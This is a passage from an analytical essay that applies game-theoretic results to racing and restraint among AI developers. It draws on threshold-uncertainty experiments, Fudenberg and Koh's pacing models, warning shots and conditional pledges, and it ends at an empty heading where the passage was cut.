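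In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) had thirty groups of six students play a ten-round game. Each student started with €40 and paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common account each round. A group had to collect €120, half of its members' combined starting money. If it succeeded, they kept the money they hadn't paid in. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability they knew from the start. Researchers have since had language models play the same game.

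| Probability of loss if the target is missed | Average kept if nobody pays | Kept if everyone pays €20 | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

At a risk of 10 per cent, the students did better on average if nobody paid, so the game was a deadlock and the failure of all ten groups was not a failure to coordinate. At 50 per cent, paying jointly and paying nothing were worth the same on average, although paying jointly removed the risk. Joint payment was clearly better only at 90 per cent, where it was worth five times as much on average as paying nothing, and half the groups still missed the target. Everyone paying nothing is also an equilibrium at that level of risk, because no student could raise €120 alone.

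These results depend on how much the target costs. Splitting the cost equally is worthwhile on average when the probability of losing everything exceeds the fraction of their wealth that players must give up. If the target had cost each student €4 instead of €20, splitting it would have been worthwhile at any risk above 10 per cent.

### Doubt about the loss and doubt about the threshold

The economist Scott Barrett showed that the effect of uncertainty on cooperation depends heavily on what the players are unsure about. Suppose that ten players each lose 30 if a disaster happens, and that each unit of restraint a player contributes reduces that player's payoff by 1. If everyone knows that preventing the disaster takes 100 units, each player can contribute 10. A player who then contributes less saves at most 10 but loses 30 in the disaster, so full contribution is stable.

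Now suppose the players don't know how bad the disaster would be. Each may lose 10 or 50, with equal probability. The average loss is still 30, so players who care only about the average behave as before.

Doubt about the threshold, by contrast, can turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma, even when everyone knows the disaster is as bad as before. If the number of units needed is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150, each unit within that range lowers the probability of disaster by one percentage point. This reduces the giver's expected loss by only 0.3, but the unit costs 1, so every player would rather give less, and nobody contributes. Yet the same unit reduces the ten players' combined expected loss by 3. If each gave 15, half of what each would lose in the disaster, they would all be safe.

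If the threshold lies between 90 and 110, each unit contributed in that range lowers the probability of disaster by five percentage points and saves its giver 1.5 on average. It is then stable for every player to contribute 11, but also for every player to contribute nothing, because no player would gain by supplying 90 units alone. Narrowing the uncertainty about the threshold therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma back into a stag hunt, in which the players still have to trust one another to contribute.

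The dividing line in this example is a range 30 units wide, where giving one more unit saves the giver exactly what it costs. Doubling the loss or halving the cost of restraint would move the line to 60. Having fewer decision-makers also helps. If two governments each decided for five of the ten players and counted all five players' losses, each unit would save the government giving it 1.5 even in the range from 50 to 150, and cooperation could survive the greater uncertainty.

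### Testing the dividing line

Barrett and Dannenberg tested this prediction in the laboratory in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. The study built on their 2012 experiment, in which doubt about the size of the loss did little harm to cooperation but doubt about the threshold made it collapse.

The later experiment had five treatments, each with ten groups of ten players. Each player could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip anyone bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few, each member lost €15. Players first proposed a group target and pledged an amount, neither of which was binding, and then decided once how many chips to buy.

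An expensive chip cost its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 it paid back. Dividing the loss of €15 by the width of the range shows what one more chip saved its buyer:

| Chips needed | One more chip saves its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | – | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0% |

Some groups avoided the loss when a chip saved more than €0.95, but none did when it saved less. This pattern fits Barrett's theory well, although with only ten groups per treatment, the difference between four successes and none could still be due to chance. Even the narrowest range of uncertainty halved the success rate.

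Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2011), in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, used groups of six players over ten rounds, as Milinski and colleagues had. Every group that knew the exact threshold reached it. Uncertainty about the threshold generally hurt cooperation, most of all when players also did not know the probabilities of the possible thresholds, which economists call ambiguity. Groups coped better with uncertainty if their members shared the burden fairly and showed early that they were willing to contribute.

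Doubt about the threshold reduced contributions in this design by less than a strict calculation implies. When the threshold could lie anywhere between €0 and €240, groups still contributed €101 on average, against €121 when they knew it was €120. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, calculated that purely self-interested players would contribute only about $11 in their version of the game. Doubt about the threshold is therefore more likely to leave a group with substantial but insufficient restraint than to stop restraint altogether.

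### A warning halfway through

Doubts about a real danger may shrink as it comes closer, so Hurlstone and colleagues gave some groups better information after the fifth of ten rounds. The 240 participants played in groups of six. Each had $40 and lost 90 per cent of what they had left if their group missed the threshold. Hurlstone and colleagues compared the treatments by counting the groups that contributed at least $120, the average threshold in every treatment.

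| What groups knew about the threshold | Average contributions | Groups that gave at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 from the start | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 | 40% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 | 70% |

The narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, so a group that starts badly can recover. Its effect on the success rate was large but not statistically significant. The wide warning, which removed 70 per cent of the doubt, made no significant difference to those contributions or to the success rate.

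Only two of the ten groups with the narrow warning gave $132, the amount that guaranteed their safety. This cost each player $22, or $2 more than an equal share of $120. Most groups stopped near the middle of the range, which left their safety to chance. AI developers who knew roughly where the danger began might also stop where catastrophe was still fairly likely.

Hurlstone and colleagues also note that, across these experiments, a group's proposals, pledges and contributions largely agree when the group knows the threshold. When it doesn't, players pledge less than they propose for the group and then contribute less than they pledged. By that standard, as long as nobody knows how much developers need to slow down, a developer's call for everyone to slow down is weak evidence of what it will do itself.

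### Paying to find out

*You Know, So I Know!* (Stangenberg and Xu, 2025) let players buy information to reduce their uncertainty, which groups in the experiments above could not do. Two players each had 10 units and could give 0, 5 or 10. The threshold was equally likely to be 10 or 20, and if they met it, each received a bonus of 15.

With only the choices of giving everything or nothing, the two thresholds produce two familiar games, and doubt produces another. Call giving everything holding back, and giving nothing racing:

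| Threshold | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 25 | 10 | 15 | Chicken |
| 20 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 0 | Stag hunt |
| 10 or 20, equally likely | 15 | 17.5 | 10 | 7.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |

A player who can't tell which of the first two games it is in does better on average by racing, whatever the other player does. The option of giving 5 weakens this result, because two players who each give 5 meet the lower threshold. AI developers face the same difficulty when they don't know whether one company's restraint would be enough or everyone's is necessary.

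A player could pay ten cents a round for a private signal that showed the right threshold 90 per cent of the time. Pairs met the threshold 27 per cent of the time when they could not buy signals, 39 per cent when they could buy them in secret, and 50 per cent when each could see whether the other had bought one, though not what it showed.

Most of the gain came from pairs where both players bought a signal. They succeeded 54 per cent of the time when purchases were secret and 69 per cent when they were visible. Pairs with one buyer succeeded about 30 per cent of the time either way, hardly more than pairs with no access to signals. Two signals that are each 90 per cent accurate agree 82 per cent of the time, so a player who has bought one and knows that the other has too can also predict what the other will do.

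Players who chose to buy signals may already have been more cooperative, so the results for these pairs may overstate the effect of information. In some sessions, a programming error also carried out players' choices as if the signals were perfectly accurate. Stangenberg and Xu recalculated the affected results, ran extra sessions without the error, and found no strong differences in behaviour.

*The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) studies the same choice in a model where simulated players imitate those who do better. Unless enough members of a group of eight cooperate, they will probably lose everything they have. Cooperating costs a player a tenth of that. If the number of cooperators required is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8, a player's contribution has a 1/9 chance of being decisive, however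 many others cooperate. Cooperating therefore pays only if the risk of loss is above 90 per cent, regardless of how confident a player is that others will cooperate.

In the model, some players pay to learn the threshold, then decide whether to cooperate based on whether it is above or below a fixed level. When information costs a tenth as much as cooperating, groups succeed more often at almost every level of risk. When it costs as much as cooperating, few players buy it, and groups generally do worse than when no information is for sale. Information is never worth more to an individual than the cost of cooperating, because a player who would otherwise cooperate blindly can save at most that cost by learning that cooperation is unnecessary or useless.

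If buyers share what they learn with their group, cooperation takes hold at lower levels of risk, although players then also leave the buying to others. In the simulations, honest errors in passing on information did little harm, but lies did much more. In one network of 100 players where high thresholds were common, 20 sources that told their neighbours no cooperation was needed cut the success rate from 81 to 12 per cent. The same number of fixed non-cooperators who sent no messages cut it to 41 per cent, so much of the damage came from the messages. The success rate recovered once the sources were gone, but that would not help if the disaster had already happened.

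The study used simulated buyers, not people, and they follow a crude rule that ignores whether their own contribution is likely to matter. The results therefore show how information can help or harm, but not how large the effect would be among companies or states.

### Players who disagree about the danger

Developers and governments know far less about AI than these players knew about their games. They have no agreed danger threshold, and nobody can derive a range for it with known probabilities. Their position is therefore closest to the ambiguity that harmed cooperation most in Dannenberg and colleagues' experiment. Estimates of the probability of catastrophe also differ widely in the surveys that Roussel and colleagues cite.

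Players who judge the risk differently may disagree about which game they are in. In Barrett's example, a player who places the threshold between 90 and 110 sees a stag hunt. One who places it between 50 and 150 sees a prisoner's dilemma, and one who thinks there is no danger sees no benefit in restraint. Promises from the other players would reassure the first player but would not persuade the other two to show restraint.

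Convinced players can sometimes make up for sceptics. If six of the ten contribute nothing, the remaining four can still supply 110 units at 27.5 each, which is just worth it to avoid a loss of 30. But this works only if some players can do more than their share, and an AI company that has already stopped training new models cannot cut back further to make up for a rival that continues.

*Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity* (Merhej, Melo and colleagues, 2022) simulated players who face unequal risks and learn from their own rewards. A group of six reached its target if at least three members gave up a tenth of their wealth. Half the population faced a higher risk than the other half, and the wider this gap, the less often groups reached the target, even though the average risk stayed the same. Players at low risk cut their contributions by more than those at high risk raised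 theirs. The result is the same if the risks are equal but players perceive them differently, so bringing their estimates closer together could help even if the average estimate did not rise.

### Tests and red lines as a visible threshold

A capability test checks whether an AI system can do something dangerous, such as carry out AI research without people or help a novice build a weapon. A red line is a capability or kind of behaviour that the parties agree not to allow. Developers could agree to pause when a model's test results cross a red line.

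Tests could help as the narrow warning did, by reducing doubt about where the danger lies. They are also likely to cost little compared with a pause, the condition under which information helped in Fernández Domingos and colleagues' model. Stangenberg and Xu's results suggest that rivals should let one another see that they are testing, even if they keep the results secret.

However, doubt would have to shrink a lot. In Barrett's example, the range has to narrow from 100 units to less than 30 to have any effect, and a test may not achieve that. A test can show what a model is able to do, but the danger also depends on how well its developers can control it. A model also has to exist before it can be tested, so the clearest warnings may come only when developers are already close to the danger.

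A red line might work without any of this knowledge, simply because everyone can see it. The objection is that an agreed line can coordinate behaviour but doesn't mark where danger begins. Climate policy has the same problem. Hurlstone and colleagues note that governments adopted 2°C as the limit for dangerous warming although scientists had not found a threshold there, and soon began to discuss 1.5°C as well. *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) warns that talk of tipping points leads people to confuse such policy benchmarks with properties of the climate.

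Barrett's example shows how a real threshold can deter cheating when an agreed one does not. Suppose that the true threshold lies anywhere from 50 to 150 and the players agree to supply 100. Each gives 10 and still faces a 50 per cent chance of losing 30, so each loses 25 on average, which is better than a certain loss of 30. But a player who secretly gives nothing raises the chance of disaster only to 60 per cent and loses 18 on average. If 100 were the real threshold, the same cheating would cause the disaster, and the cheat would lose 30.

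The other players have to punish a cheat themselves. If they would all stop contributing once they noticed a breach, a cheat would lose 30 instead of 25, and the agreement could hold. A more cautious agreement gives the players more to lose if it collapses. If they agree to supply 150 units, each gives up 15 and faces no danger, so a collapse would make each player lose another 15 instead of another 5. The gain from cheating unnoticed also grows, from 7 to 10.5, so a more cautious agreement needs better monitoring.

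An agreed limit on AI development is therefore useful if the parties set it well below the point where danger is likely to begin, and if they can detect a breach and respond in time. It becomes harmful if developers treat everything below it as safe and rush to reach it.

### Where AI differs from the climate game

A known threshold can sustain cooperation only if the reward for racing alone is small enough. In Milinski and colleagues' game, a student who kept all €40 gained only the money, but a developer or state that races while others hold back may gain power over them. If the average loss from missing the threshold is 30 in Barrett's example with a known threshold, a player who stops contributing saves 10 and loses 30. If racing alone also brings power that the player values at more than 20, it will race even though it knows exactly where the danger begins.

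The same prize makes restraint more dangerous for the others. In the climate game, a player who contributed to a failed effort lost money they would probably have lost anyway. But a state that held back while a rival built superintelligence could end up under that rival's control even if no disaster followed. This risk lowers S, the payoff from holding back alone, and raises the tipping belief.

Contributions in these experiments also differ from restraint by AI developers. Money that students paid into the common account stayed there, whereas a developer can end a pause overnight. One player's euro could replace another's, but under the weakest-link rule, extra caution by other developers does not make up for one reckless developer. Players also saw their group's contributions after every round, or at least knew what others had pledged, while a company can hide much of what it is training.

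AI developers have one advantage over the players in the climate experiments. They can raise the danger threshold through safety research, whereas the players had to meet whatever threshold the experimenters set.

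## Racing and slowing down over time

In most of the games so far, players choose once between holding back and racing. AI developers, however, can change speed from month to month as they watch one another, and safety research advances in the meantime. Restraint is easier if a developer can notice a rival speeding up and respond before the race is over.

### Two firms and a moving danger threshold

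In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. Safety research raises the danger threshold at a fixed speed g. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can strike at any moment and end both firms' profits for good. Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed g.

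Three numbers decide what happens:

- α is how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability.
- β is how fast its profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows. It is smaller than α, so equal progress makes both firms richer.
- The hazard is the rate at which disaster strikes above the threshold. It may rise as the leader gets further ahead of safety. The effective hazard reduces this to one number, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth just as much.

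Take Fudenberg and Koh's example, with α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and an effective hazard of 0.9. If the hazard is constant, it means a 59 per cent chance of disaster within one unit of time. For two firms that start level at the threshold, the rates are:

| Speeds | Growth of the firm's profit | Hazard | Growth minus hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| It races, its rival paces | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
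| Both race | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| It paces, its rival races | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |

The firms discount future profit at a rate of r = 3. A firm's payoff per unit of its current profit is 1/(3 − x), where x is the figure in the last column. If each firm had to choose one speed and keep it, the payoffs would be R = 0.400, T = 0.417, P = 0.345 and S = 0.256, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

However, the firms can change course over time. If one starts to race, the other sees it at once and races too, so the first firm gets 0.345 instead of 0.417. A firm that tries to race alone therefore does no better than under joint racing and worse than under joint pacing. Skyrms's point that repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt applies here, except that the firms observe each other continuously instead of playing separate rounds.

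The same change occurs at other hazards:

| Hazard | R | T | P | S | If firms choose once | If they see each other's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.556 | 0.435 | 0.303 | Deadlock | Only racing is stable |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.345 | 0.256 | Prisoner's dilemma | Racing and pacing are both stable |
| 1.5 | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.286 | 0.222 | Stag hunt | Pacing is stable, universal racing is not |

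The last column gives Fudenberg and Koh's main result. "Stable" means the strategies form an equilibrium in which each firm's speed depends only on the current positions of the two firms and the threshold. The boundaries are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, which are 0.5 and 1.0 in the example.

Each boundary is the point where the growth a firm gives up equals the danger it avoids. When two firms slow from speed 1 to speed g together, each loses (1 − g)(α − β) in growth, because its rival's slower progress makes up for part of the loss. If the hazard is below that amount, both would rather race. A leader that slows down alone loses the full (1 − g)α. If the hazard is above that amount, a leader at the threshold gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never will, so a pattern of everyone always racing cannot last. Between the boundaries, a firm gains by slowing down only if its rival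 does too.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle region with a leader that is at the threshold and 0.1 ahead of its rival. If it slows to the pace of safety, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. What the slowdown is worth depends on what the rival does next:

| Leader's choice | Rival races after catching up | Rival paces after catching up |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 0.3396 | 0.3699 |
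| Keep racing | 0.3448 | 0.3448 |

This is a stag hunt spread over time. The leader gives up its lead first and finds out later whether its restraint was worthwhile. It loses 0.0052 if the rival races on and gains 0.0251 if the rival paces, so slowing down is worthwhile if it believes the chance that the rival will pace is above about 17 per cent (its tipping belief). If the leader keeps racing, a rival that would have paced never catches up, and races too. When two firms are level, each risks even less, because it can slow down briefly, see whether the other follows, and speed up again if it doesn't.

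Racing can still continue in the middle region. If each firm expects the other to ignore a slowdown, neither slows down, so neither learns that the other would have responded.

### Waiting for the follower

In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up with the leader. This does not add to the danger, which depends only on the leader's capability. If the follower slowed down instead, the leader would have to wait longer for joint pacing to begin and would be less willing to wait at all. The follower's racing is temporary here, whereas in the one-shot model of Roussel and colleagues, the leader's restraint could leave the follower racing permanently.

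The leader will give up its lead only if the lead is small enough. With a constant hazard of 0.9, it waits if its lead is below about 0.29. If the lead is larger, the wait would be so long that the leader prefers to race forever and accept the danger.

The two firms must also slow down early enough. Capabilities already above the threshold keep creating risk during a pause until safety catches up. In the example, two evenly matched firms pause if they are less than about 0.06 above the threshold, a distance they would cover by racing for an eighth of a time unit. If they are further above it, they keep racing, because the lost growth and exposure to disaster while safety catches up would outweigh the gains from pacing afterwards.

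That choice makes sense only if a firm loses nothing but its profits in a disaster, as Fudenberg and Koh assume. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society. Managers who expected to die in the disaster would count at least part of that harm.

Faster safety research helps by shortening the pause and reducing the growth lost to pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the lower boundary falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and the upper from 1.0 to 0.8, so a hazard of 0.9 becomes high enough to rule out universal racing. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance from the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can race.

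The model takes g as given, but AI developers partly determine it. A company that moves engineers from capabilities to safety, as Anthropic did in November, slows its own progress and raises g. A developer could also argue that safety researchers need to study the newest models, in which case slowing down would lower g. Either effect would change the value of pacing.

Two papers on competition between states also consider the gap between a leader and a laggard. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, examines when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard avoids the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. *The IAEA Solution* considers a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.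 This pact can be self-enforcing, but when supremacy is very valuable, it prevents a race only when the gap is of certain sizes. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader instead shares nothing and lets the follower catch up.

### When a rival's progress is hidden

AI companies build and use models internally before the public sees them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it. Until it is deployed, a new capability is invisible to the rival and brings neither profit nor risk. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing can build a lead throughout the delay, and it keeps that lead when the rival responds.

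If the hazard is below the lower boundary, pacing is not an equilibrium, whatever the delay. If the hazard is at or above the upper boundary, pacing can be an equilibrium however long the delay is. Between the boundaries, pacing can be an equilibrium only if the delay is short enough. Joint racing is an equilibrium in every case.

With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other values as before, the limit is about 0.61 units of time. Delays well below that limit still make cooperation harder. The table compares a firm that races from the start with one that paces until it sees its rival racing. R is 0.400 and P is 0.345 throughout.

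| Delay | T | S | Tipping belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.345 | 0.345 | Close to 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.360 | 0.316 | 42% |
| 0.2 | 0.372 | 0.297 | 63% |
| 0.3 | 0.382 | 0.284 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 0.395 | 0.269 | 94% |
| 0.61 | 0.400 | 0.265 | 100% |

A longer delay raises T, because a firm that cheats has more time before its rival responds, and lowers S, because a firm that holds back alone takes longer to find out that its rival is racing. At a delay of 0.2, joint pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing is already risk-dominant. So two firms could meet Fudenberg and Koh's condition for pacing and still race because each fears that the other will.

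The limit depends on how dangerous the technology is and how patient the firms are. It is 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6 and 0.35 at a hazard of 0.8. The firms in the example are very impatient. With a discount rate of 3, they value a profit one unit of time away at 5 per cent of a profit today. Halving the rate to 1.5 raises the limit from 0.61 to about 1.41. Fudenberg and Koh do not define their unit of time in calendar terms, so these figures cannot be converted into months for real companies.

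They conclude that a firm can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance to outside evaluators who work inside the company. Rivals would then learn of a new capability sooner. How well such evaluators could verify a pledge is a separate question.

The assumption that a hidden model creates no risk fits dangers that come from public use, but not loss of control, which could begin inside the laboratory. If hidden models were dangerous, a firm racing in secret would run the risk sooner, which would lower T. But its rival would share the danger without knowing about it, and would have no reason to respond.

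### Stopping for good

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, makes stopping irreversible. Each of two firms advances at full speed until it stops, after which it keeps its technology and profits but cannot start again. Once both have stopped, there is no further danger. This would be right if disaster lay at some unknown level of technology, because firms that had stopped could never reach it.

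If firms can immediately see each other stop, the race never goes beyond the point where a firm would stop if it believed its rival's technology to be frozen. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and want to stop too. The argument extends to more than two firms. Each firm that stops can count on the rest to notice, until only one is left and it also prefers to stop.

If a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay, racing forever can also be an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, with a hazard of 1 and a discount rate of 0.1, racing forever is an equilibrium only if the delay averages more than 15 units of time. With an average delay of 15, the rival has about a 6 per cent chance of noticing a stop before disaster strikes. A chance this small can justify stopping first because the firms are patient and value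 joint survival about 8.5 times as much as racing to the end.

Faster news does not always help if a firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8 per cent chance that the other is rational:

| Average delay before a stop is known | What rational firms can do |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 | Stop together immediately, or race forever |
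| Between 0.56 and 2.3 | Only race forever |
| Less than 0.56 | Stop first and expect a rational rival to follow |

When news travels slowly, checking whether the other firm has stopped takes so long that a firm does better to stop at the agreed moment and hope the other does too. As news gets faster, a firm loses less by racing until it can confirm that the other has stopped, so both wait for confirmation and neither stops. If news travels very fast, a firm can stop first without losing too much. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore undo an agreement to stop together, and naming one firm to stop first would not solve the problem unless news travelled even faster.

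### Short races and long ones

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms always have time to respond because neither ever wins outright. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), by contrast, models a race with a finish line. Each developer earns a small benefit every round and needs a certain number of rounds of work to win a large prize. Developers who ignore safety work s times as fast, but may lose everything in a setback. Simulated developers copy those who do better.

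In a short race the prize matters far more than the benefits along the way. Measured in shares of the prize over the time a safe race takes, R is 0.5 and S is close to 0. With s = 1.5, the other payoffs depend on the risk of a setback:

| Risk of a setback | T | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.20 | 0.60 | Deadlock |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.375 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 70% | 0.45 | 0.225 | Stag hunt, with racing risk-dominant |
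| 80% | 0.30 | 0.15 | Stag hunt, with holding back risk-dominant |

Han and colleagues divide this range into three zones. If the risk is below 1 − 1/s (33 per cent here), developers race and are better off for it. If it is above 1 − 1/(3s) (78 per cent), they learn to develop safely without regulation. In the middle zone they race, although they would do better if they all developed safely, and regulation improves their welfare only in this zone. The upper boundary is the point where developing safely becomes risk-dominant, so the middle zone contains both prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts.

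Some simulated developers start out safe and then copy whatever their opponent did in the previous round. In a short race this strategy makes little difference, because an opponent that ignores safety from the start gains one round's advantage, keeps it, and takes the whole prize before retaliation can hurt it. In a long race the benefits of each round matter more than the prize, and retaliation has time to reduce the opponent's benefits, so safe strategies do well.

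For long races with little risk, Han and colleagues recommend encouraging developers to take more risks. In their example, two careless developers each earn 2 per round because they spend nothing on safety, while two safe ones each earn 1. But this comparison counts only the developers' own gains and setbacks, so it would not justify risking a disaster that also kills people outside the race.

In a short race with more than two teams, the dilemma zone grows and the zone of voluntary safety disappears, because it is more likely that at least one team will cut corners and win. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on Fudenberg and Koh's September model, which has only two firms.

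The model also omits the possibility that a leading firm could use its AI to take over or disable its rival. Even a slight chance of this could make secret racing worth more than joint pacing. With a hidden delay of 0.3, for instance, secret racing is worth 0.382 and joint pacing 0.400. If the secret lead also brought a 1 per cent chance of a takeover worth ten times as much as joint pacing, racing would be worth about 0.418. Observation therefore protects a restrained developer only if it can still catch up after it discovers the cheating.

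### Knowing how close a rival is

Knowing a rival's progress is different from knowing whether it is cheating. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states that race to deploy a dangerous military technology and must trade safety for speed. Each state's ability may be unknown to everyone, known only to that state, or public.

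In the model, revealing states' abilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. States that learn they are far apart compete less, because the outcome is already fairly clear, while those that learn they are close have more reason to cut corners. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly increases the chance of victory.

Armstrong and colleagues find that knowledge of rivals' progress increases the danger, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that observation makes pacing easier. The two results are compatible because developers can use the information differently in each model. Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety once, so a team that learns a rival is close learns only how much a small cut in safety is worth. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a breach they observe. Publishing capability test results could therefore intensify a race between developers who have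 no agreement, but help to stabilise one between developers who do.

How close the rivals are to AGI also matters. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that reliable monitoring reduces racing as long as it shows that the rival is far from AGI, because the leader can then take its time over safety. But once monitoring shows that one side is close, the other may deploy an unsafe system early to avoid losing everything. This doesn't happen in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because neither firm can win.

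### Whether a warning shot would slow the race

A warning shot is a disaster serious enough to show that AI is dangerous but small enough to survive. Tan concludes that one would not bring rivals together unless it also led governments to change the payoffs, although many people expect that it would.

His argument begins with a player that must choose between deploying AGI first and letting its rival do so. Suppose that AGI costs 10 to deploy and has a 60 per cent chance of being safe. If it is safe, it is worth 100 to the player that deploys it and nothing to the other. If it is unsafe, each side loses 500, whoever deployed it. On average, the player gets −150 if it deploys (60 from the prize, minus an expected loss of 200, minus the cost of 10) and −200 if it lets its rival deploy, so deploying is better by 50. If unsafe AGI would make each side lose 1,000 instead, the payoffs fall to −350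 and −400, but the difference is still 50 because the player faces the same expected loss whoever deploys.

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prize values where players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. In this example, they deploy whenever the prize is worth more than about 17, but deploying is profitable on average only if the prize is worth more than 350. If the loss from the disaster is 1,000, the second threshold rises to about 683 while the first stays the same, so a worse disaster widens the region without deterring anyone.

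A player that believes it is more cautious than its rival has a stronger incentive to race. If it thinks its own AGI has a 70 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 50 per cent, doubling the loss from a disaster from 500 to 1,000 raises the advantage of deploying first from 160 to 260. A warning shot that makes disaster look worse could therefore lead such a player to speed up.

All of this depends on the assumption that somebody will deploy. Tan defends it by arguing that the race is already under way, so a player has to take its rival's acceleration as given. He contrasts this with the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, in which countries decide before the race begins whether to enter it. But his comparison leaves out the outcome in which neither side deploys.

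If neither player deploys, each gets 0, so R = 0. In the example with equal safety, T = −150 and S = −200. If both rush and each has an even chance of being first, P = −175. These payoffs form a stag hunt with a tipping belief of 14 per cent. If the loss from a disaster doubles to 1,000, P − S stays at 25 because the loss cancels out, but R − T rises from 150 to 350, so the tipping belief falls to 7 per cent. Even when each player thinks it is the safer one, doubling the loss lowers the tipping belief from 47 to 35 per cent.

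A warning shot can therefore help even with Tan's payoffs, but only if each side sees some chance that the other will hold back. Tan is pessimistic because he sets that chance at zero. His proposed remedies would work even at zero. One is a large deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys AGI without a safety certificate. Another is to share the prize. If the loser received half of it, deploying first would bring no extra gain and would still reduce the developer's payoff by 10.

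In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the effect of a warning depends on what firms learn from it. If they learn that the hazard above the threshold is 0.9 rather than 0.3, pacing becomes possible, but they still have to coordinate on it. If they learn that the hazard is 1.5, universal racing is no longer an equilibrium. But a warning might reveal that the danger threshold is lower than they thought and that they passed it some time ago. Firms that care only about profit may conclude that it is too late for a pause to help them, and keep racing.

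In Han and colleagues' model, a warning changes how developers behave only if it moves the risk they perceive across a boundary. In a short race with s = 1.5, raising the perceived risk from 40 to 70 per cent would leave them racing, while raising it from 70 to 80 per cent would lead most of them to develop safely. This is the risk that a careless developer will itself suffer a setback, so an accident at one company would raise the risk that others perceive only if they believed the same carelessness could ruin them too.

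## Conditional pledges, treaties and verification

An agreement to hold back can change players' payoffs or their beliefs about what others will do. Talk changes only their beliefs. Conditional pledges raise S, the payoff from holding back alone, and penalties, inspections and threats lower T, the payoff from racing alone.

### Pledges that bind only if others sign

Suppose two developers face the payoffs R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, and each can sign a pledge to hold back that takes effect only if both sign. If only one signs, both remain free to race, so the signer gets 2 instead of 0 and the other gets 2 instead of 3. Signing therefore yields 4 if the other developer signs and 2 if it doesn't, while refusing yields 2 in either case. The same is true if T is 5, as in a prisoner's dilemma, provided that neither developer can break the pledge once it takes effect.

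Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, separates the two effects with the example of a town that needs a dike. A dike six feet high saves everyone, and a lower one is useless. The table shows what one resident gets:

| | Helps, others don't | Helps, others do | Stays home, others don't | Stays home, others do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme | −100 | 900 | 0 | 950 |
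| Work starts only if enough people come | 0 | 900 | 0 | 950 |
| Work starts only if everyone comes | 0 | 900 | 0 | 0 |

If building starts only once enough people have come, residents need not fear wasting their effort, but each still does best to stay at home while the others build. Requiring everyone to come before building starts also removes the temptation to stay at home.

Economists call this kind of offer an assurance contract. Its weakness is that nobody signing is still an equilibrium. If signing takes even a little effort, such as walking to the town hall, residents who expect the contract to fail will stay home, and so it fails. For a government, the equivalent of the walk is the political effort of getting a treaty ratified.

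Requiring every player to sign also gives each one a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, is still not in force because 44 named states must all ratify it first. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, needed ratification by only eleven states that together used two thirds of the world's ozone-depleting chemicals, and it entered into force in 1989. A lower threshold is easier to reach, but players are again tempted to stay out.

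### What refunds achieve

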